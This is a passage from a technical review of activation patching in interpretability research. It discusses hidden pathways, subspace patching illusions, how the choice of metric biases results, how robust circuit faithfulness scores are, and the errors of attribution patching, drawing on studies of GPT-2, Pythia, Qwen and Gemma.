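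An unnatural activation is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore what is unusual about it. However, it could activate a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but can affect the output. Grant and colleagues built a small example in which one unit computes $\max(0, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. The unit is zero for every natural activation in the example's two classes, A and B. Adding the mean difference to the class B activation $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, which raises the unit to 0.5. The network then outputs A, as the experimenter intended, but only because of a unit that natural examples of A never activate.

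Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, found a similar problem when patching a subspace, meaning one or a few directions within an activation. Let $u$ be a direction that varies between prompts but has no effect on the output, and let $v$ be a perpendicular direction that affects the output but normally stays constant. If two activations differ by $a\,u$, patching the whole activation adds $a\,u$, and the output stays the same. Patching only along the diagonal between $u$ and $v$ adds

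$$\frac{a}{2}(u + v),$$

which shifts $v$ by $a/2$ and changes the output. The experimenter might conclude that the model uses this diagonal direction to store the information, although $v$ never carries it in a natural run.

Makelov and colleagues, who include Nanda, produced such cases in the indirect object task and factual recall. In the indirect object task, patching one direction in an MLP layer changed the answer probabilities substantially, while patching the whole layer had no such effect. They argue these cases should be common, but don't claim that subspace patching is inherently unsuitable for interpretability.

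In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling these cases illusions. They argue that the definition also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, so using it can lead researchers to reject good ones. They attribute the examples found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its interventions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both papers.

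Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, two Pythia models and Qwen2.5-7B to test how often interventions use them. Each test added 24 units with thresholds above the highest value any benchmark prompt produced, so the units were inactive in ordinary runs but an intervention could activate them. Switching the units off showed whether a successful intervention had depended on them.

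Optimised interventions often worked through the planted pathways. Unlike ordinary patching, distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction until swapping it between prompts produces the desired answer. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", three of the four kinds of planted pathway supplied most of the decision in 81–100% of DAS's successes. On subject–verb agreement, the share ranged from 0.2% in GPT-2 to 76% in Qwen. The training rewards the right answer however the model reaches it, so the trained direction can end up using a planted pathway.

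Liu and Chen then looked for signs of hidden pathways in the unmodified models. They forced later neurons to stay within the ranges seen in natural runs with the same answer, and checked whether this removed more than a typical run's logit difference. For patches that replaced the whole residual stream at one layer and position, this never happened in a successful case. For every standard intervention, including ordinary DAS, the rate was at most 0.8% in GPT-2 and Pythia and zero in Qwen.

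The exception was a restricted form of DAS, in which Liu and Chen excluded the directions most likely to carry the real signal: the activations' main direction of variation and the direction that ordinary DAS had found. In Qwen, 49 of the restricted method's 154 successes on subject–verb agreement depended on neurons outside their normal ranges. In the same test on the larger Pythia model, none of the 2,232 successes across three tasks depended on such neurons.

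These findings support the guide's preference for ordinary patches between prompts, but they don't directly test its comparison with ablation, because Liu and Chen included neither zero nor mean ablation. The findings also cast doubt on closeness to natural activations as a sign of safety, because on the pronoun task, successes that depended on planted pathways tended to be closer to natural activations than genuine successes were.

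The rates in unmodified models may also be low because the check misses some cases. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on models with planted pathways, it caught 80–94% of the successes that depended on neurons leaving their normal ranges, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

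## Choosing the metric

After each patch, the experimenter needs a metric to measure how far the output has moved. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that people often treat the choice of metric as an afterthought, although the wrong one can mislead, especially in exploratory patching. In confirmatory patching, the question is closer to yes-or-no, so they expect all the metrics to agree.

### The candidates

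Let $z_r$ be the logit of the right answer and $z_w$ the logit of a chosen wrong answer. In the indirect object task, these are the logits of "Mary" and "John". The usual metrics are:

- Single logit: $z_r$.
- Logit difference: $z_r - z_w$.
- Probability: $P(r) = e^{z_r} / \sum_i e^{z_i}$, where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.
- Log probability: $\log P(r) = z_r - \log \sum_i e^{z_i}$.
- Rank: the number of tokens with a higher logit than the right answer. Accuracy is the share of prompts on which this number is 0.
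- KL divergence: $\sum_i P_{\text{clean}}(i) \log \frac{P_{\text{clean}}(i)}{P(i)}$, which measures how far the whole output distribution is from the clean run's. It is 0 when the two match.

Subtracting one answer's log probability from another's cancels the sum over the vocabulary, so the difference in log probabilities equals the logit difference.

Researchers often rescale the logit difference (LD) so that they can compare prompts and tasks:

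$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

A value of 0 means the patched run is no better than the corrupted one, and 1 means it matches the clean run. Values can fall outside this range, for instance when denoising a negative head makes the corrupted run worse. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how models pick the largest of several numbers, reports a score of this kind alongside accuracy. In some of its cases, almost no patch changes the answer, but the score still measures how far the logits moved.

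The metric can also measure something inside the model. For example, measuring a name mover head's attention to "Mary" helps find the components that control that head.

### Why the guide prefers logit difference

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend computing several metrics, since this costs little compared with running the model. Where the metrics disagree, they trust logit difference most. Their main reason is that the residual stream is a sum. If each component $k$ adds a vector $c_k$ to the final stream, then

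$$z_r - z_w = \frac{1}{s} \sum_k (u_r - u_w) \cdot c_k,$$

where $u_r$ and $u_w$ are the directions from which the model reads the two logits. The scale factor $s$ comes from layer normalisation, which rescales the stream just before the model computes its logits. As long as $s$ stays about the same, each component's output adds its own amount to the logit difference. A head that always takes 1 off the logit of a repeated name gives Mary a lead of 1 over John, whatever the other heads contribute.

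Probabilities don't add up this way. If there are only two possible answers, the logit difference is the log-odds of the right one, and

$$P(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_r - z_w)}}.$$

A component that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability from 26.9% to 73.1% if the difference starts at −1, but only from 98.2% to 99.8% if it starts at 4. Measured by probability, the component looks about 30 times as important in the first case, even though its effect on the logit difference is the same.

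The guide's experiment on GPT-2 medium shows how the choice of metric affects a sweep across layers. It plots the metrics at each layer for the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of". Rank jumps near layer 15, where the right answer moves into second place and then first, but doesn't reflect any of the other changes. Probability jumps near layer 17, although the logit difference rises only modestly there. Log probability levels off after layer 17, because it can hardly increase once the right answer is the model's top guess. A researcher might therefore identify either layer 15 or layer 17 as the important one, depending on whether they looked only at rank or only at probability.

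Logit difference is also more specific. Suppose a head raises the logits of all names equally. This helps the model answer with a name, but doesn't help it choose between Mary and John. It raises Mary's probability and log probability without changing the logit difference. Log probability is also ambiguous because it rises whether a patch raises the right answer's logit or lowers those of its competitors, and different mechanisms may cause these two effects.

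Heimersheim and Nanda summarise the trade-offs in a table, which looks like this in compact form:

| Metric | Continuous? | Linear in the model's confidence? | Separates "Mary or John?" from "is it a name?" | Can damage look like success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Single logit | yes | typically | yes | maybe |
| Log probability | yes | not near P = 1 | no | no |
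| Probability | yes | no | no | no |
| Rank or accuracy | no | no | no | no |

According to the guide's table, a single logit separates "Mary or John?" from "is it a name?", but according to its text, this metric can pick up components that raise many logits at once. A single logit also has an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to every logit leaves the output probabilities unchanged.

Discrete metrics are poorly suited to exploratory work because most behaviours depend on many components. A component that contributes a lot without pushing the model over the threshold appears to do nothing, while one that happens to push it over appears to be responsible for the whole effect. Discrete metrics are more useful for confirming a circuit, when the experimenter may want to know whether the model gets the answer right.

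Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, followed the advice to use several metrics. They studied how Google's Gemma 3 27B computes its stated confidence in an answer. Because there are several confidence levels, one metric was the logit of the level chosen in the clean run minus the average logit of the others. The other two were the stated confidence and how often its first token changed. After corrupting the answer, they restored the activation at the line break that follows it, and all three metrics partly recovered. Restoring the activation at the next token had essentially no effect on any of them.

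### When damage looks like recovery

The main flaw of the logit difference is that a patch can raise it by lowering the wrong answer's logit instead of raising the right answer's. This is a particular concern in denoising, where the corrupted run usually starts out favouring the wrong answer. Suppose the logit difference is +4 in the clean run and −4 in the corrupted run. A patch that damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit brings the difference to 0. The recovery score is then (0 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.5, which wrongly suggests that the patch restored half of the behaviour.

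The guide's remedy is to check the logit or log probability of each answer separately. Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, did this for five models with one to two billion parameters. The prompts redefined a word, for example by saying that "small" means "big", and then asked for a synonym of "small". The right answer is "big", but the word's ordinary meaning favours "tiny". In a matching neutral prompt, a word with no strong associations replaced "small". Copying activations from the neutral prompt at three positions restored 92–106% of the lead that the right answer had lost.

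However, the right answer's logit rose in only one of the five models, by 0.17. In the other four it fell by between 1.38 and 6.97, and its lead recovered because the wrong answer's logit fell further. These falls don't show that the patch damaged the models, since part of each may be a shift in every token's logit, which would not affect the output. Log probabilities would settle the question because such a shift doesn't change them.

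A control experiment provides better evidence that the recovery was real. Han-yu Wang repeated the patch with activations from a different item. If the original patch had been merely destructive, this change would not have mattered. The wrong answer's logit fell more than before, by 5.3 to 13.7, but the right answer's logit fell by 7.6 to 16.9, so its lead shrank instead of recovering. Tracking only the wrong answer's logit would have made these patches look successful.

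### What probability misses

Zhang and Nanda showed that the metric can change where a model appears to recall a fact. Kevin Meng's team had argued that recall happens at the subject's last token. Zhang and Nanda restored MLP layers in GPT-2 XL at every position and compared the total effect at the last subject token with that at the middle subject tokens.

| Corruption | Ratio by probability | Ratio by logit difference |
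|---|---|---|
| Replacing the subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Adding Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

The last token stands out in probability whether the corruption adds noise or replaces the subject with another. In logit difference, it is only slightly ahead when the subject is replaced, and it falls behind the middle tokens under noise. The original claim therefore looks stronger when measured by probability, which exaggerates changes near a threshold.

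Probability can also miss negative heads, which lower the score of the right answer. When Zhang and Nanda changed the second "John" to "Mary", the average probability of the original answer dropped to 0.03. Denoising a negative head can lower that probability further, but not below zero, so the effect can't go below −0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the mean, which put the lower cutoff at −0.027. L11H10, one of the two negative name movers, had an effect of −0.022 and went undetected, although it was detected with both logit difference and KL divergence.

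Replacing all three names with unrelated ones made the problem worse. The probability of the original answer fell to 0.0005, and neither negative head was detectable by probability, though both were still detectable by logit difference. Probability has the same limitation in noising when the clean run already gives the right answer a probability near 1, because removing a negative head can hardly raise it further.

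### Scoring a whole circuit

Negative heads also make "performance recovered" ambiguous. If a model's helpful heads add 6 to the logit difference and its negative heads subtract 3, the total is 3. A proposed circuit with half of the helpful contribution and no negative heads also reaches 3, so it scores 100% even though it is incomplete. A circuit with all the helpful heads and no negative ones scores 200%.

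Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem. They mention a 2023 proposal by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, including Heimersheim, to use KL divergence. This metric penalises a circuit for doing better or worse than the model, so it penalises the 200% circuit. It detects the other circuit only if that circuit's output differs from the model's on particular prompts or on other tokens.

KL divergence responds to any change in the output, including changes unrelated to the task. In noising, it also doesn't distinguish helpful heads from harmful ones, because removing either kind moves the output away from the clean run.

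A circuit's score also depends on the state of the rest of the model. Vaidyanathan and colleagues noised the 26 heads of GPT-2 small's indirect object circuit together, using sentences with three unrelated names, and the logit difference fell by 4.75. When they noised all 144 heads, it fell by only 3.68. If noising every head is set to 100%, the circuit scores 129%.

The discrepancy comes from the other 118 heads. Noising them lowers the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already noised. They normally help, but without the circuit they push the model towards the wrong name. Noising all the heads did less harm than noising only the circuit on 860 of the 1,000 prompt pairs, so the discrepancy is not just a result of averaging.

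The most common score for a circuit is its faithfulness to the full model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues replaced everything outside their indirect object circuit with average activations and found that 87% of the logit difference remained. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, tested how much faithfulness scores depend on the method. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same method.

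Several reasonable changes to the ablation method affected the score. Ablating connections instead of whole heads raised it substantially. Ablating at every token position, instead of only where the circuit leaves a head out, lowered it. Using activations from individual prompts instead of averages also lowered it, though the difference was not statistically significant when ablating connections. Some combinations gave scores above 100% or below 0%. The version that ablated connections at specific positions had a median well over 100%, which Miller and colleagues found concerning because this version best matches the circuit that Wang's team had proposed.

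The score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. If the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 0.5, averaging first gives 1.75 / 2.05, or 85%. Dividing first gives 75% and 500%, which average 288%. In the real data, Miller and colleagues also got higher scores by dividing first, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. Wang's team averaged first, which limits the effect of such outliers but hides how poorly the circuit matches the model on many individual prompts.

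Miller and colleagues conclude that a circuit can be optimal for a set of prompts only once the experimenter has also specified the ablation and the metric. One example is a tiny transformer compiled from a program that calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only positional information, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not if the experimenter copies the activation from another input, which preserves it. Whether the connection belongs in the circuit depends on whether tracking position counts as part of the task.

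In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this dependence by finding circuits without corrupted prompts. They look for patterns that the model's gradients share across paraphrases of the same prompt. On twelve tasks in two small models, their method matched or beat standard methods based on attribution patching. But they scored the resulting circuits by inserting corrupted activations, so the evaluation still depends on the choice of corruption.

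The number of prompts adds further uncertainty, which Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes to report as a confidence interval. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over $n$ independently sampled tests, the true mean lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

of the measured one with probability at least $1 - \delta$. At 95% confidence, 100 tests give a margin of about 0.14, and a margin of 0.05 takes 738 tests. This formula assumes that the experimenter fixed the number of tests in advance. For people who check the results as they come in and stop when they look convincing, Asiaee provides intervals that remain valid at every check. In experiments on image classifiers and GPT-2 small's indirect object circuits, these methods showed that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

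Asiaee clips recovery scores to between 0 and 1, which hides negative effects. A patch with a recovery of −0.2 on half the prompts and +0.2 on the other half has an average recovery of 0, but its clipped average is 0.1. A negative head that worsens performance on every prompt scores 0, the same as an irrelevant head.

### How far effects add up

Heimersheim and Nanda claim in their summary that most patching effects are linear and additive in logit space, but their argument from the sum in the residual stream supports this only for a component's direct contribution to the logits. A patch also changes the input to later layers, which need not respond linearly.

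Attribution patching relies on that response being close to linear. Instead of running the model again for each component, it estimates every effect from the gradient of the metric. If a patch changes an activation $a$ by $\delta$, and $M$ is the metric, then

$$M(a + \delta) - M(a) \approx \nabla M(a) \cdot \delta.$$

One backward pass through the model supplies the gradients for all the components, which makes the method attractive for large models. The estimate is exact if $M$ is linear between the two activations. Otherwise, the largest part of the error is usually

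$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta,$$

where $H$ describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes.

In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) compared these estimates with real patches in 14 combinations of model and task, using models with up to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, the average error was 15–22% of the range of true effects on the indirect object task, 7–44% on a task about choosing a later year, and 42–69% on factual recall. The indirect object corruption swapped names, while the other two tasks' corruptions replaced a word with a random token, so the larger errors on factual recall do not necessarily mean that it is less linear.

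Attribution patching can underestimate a component's effect enough to hide it. In GPT-2 small, it underestimated the effect of head L4H11 in the indirect object circuit by a factor of 4.4, ranking the head 27th, while activation patching ranked it 7th. Zhang and Wang traced most of the error to the layers after the patched component. Curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component's own activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated.

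Adding the second-order term to the estimate usually reduced the error. On the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, it cut the error from 18% to 12%, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps cut it to 3%. In Pythia-410M, the single correction overshot and raised the error from 22% to 47%, while five steps brought it down to 18%. Estimates for factual recall improved much less, with errors of 32–64% even after five steps.

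These experiments don't cleanly test the guide's claim, because Zhang and Wang used the log probability of the right answer as their metric. Log probability levels off as the model becomes confident, so some of the nonlinearity may come from the metric itself. But Vaidyanathan and colleagues used logit difference and still found large gaps between noising and denoising effects, which would be equal if effects added up. Logit difference avoids the distortion from converting logits to probabilities, but the layers between the patch and the output are still nonlinear.
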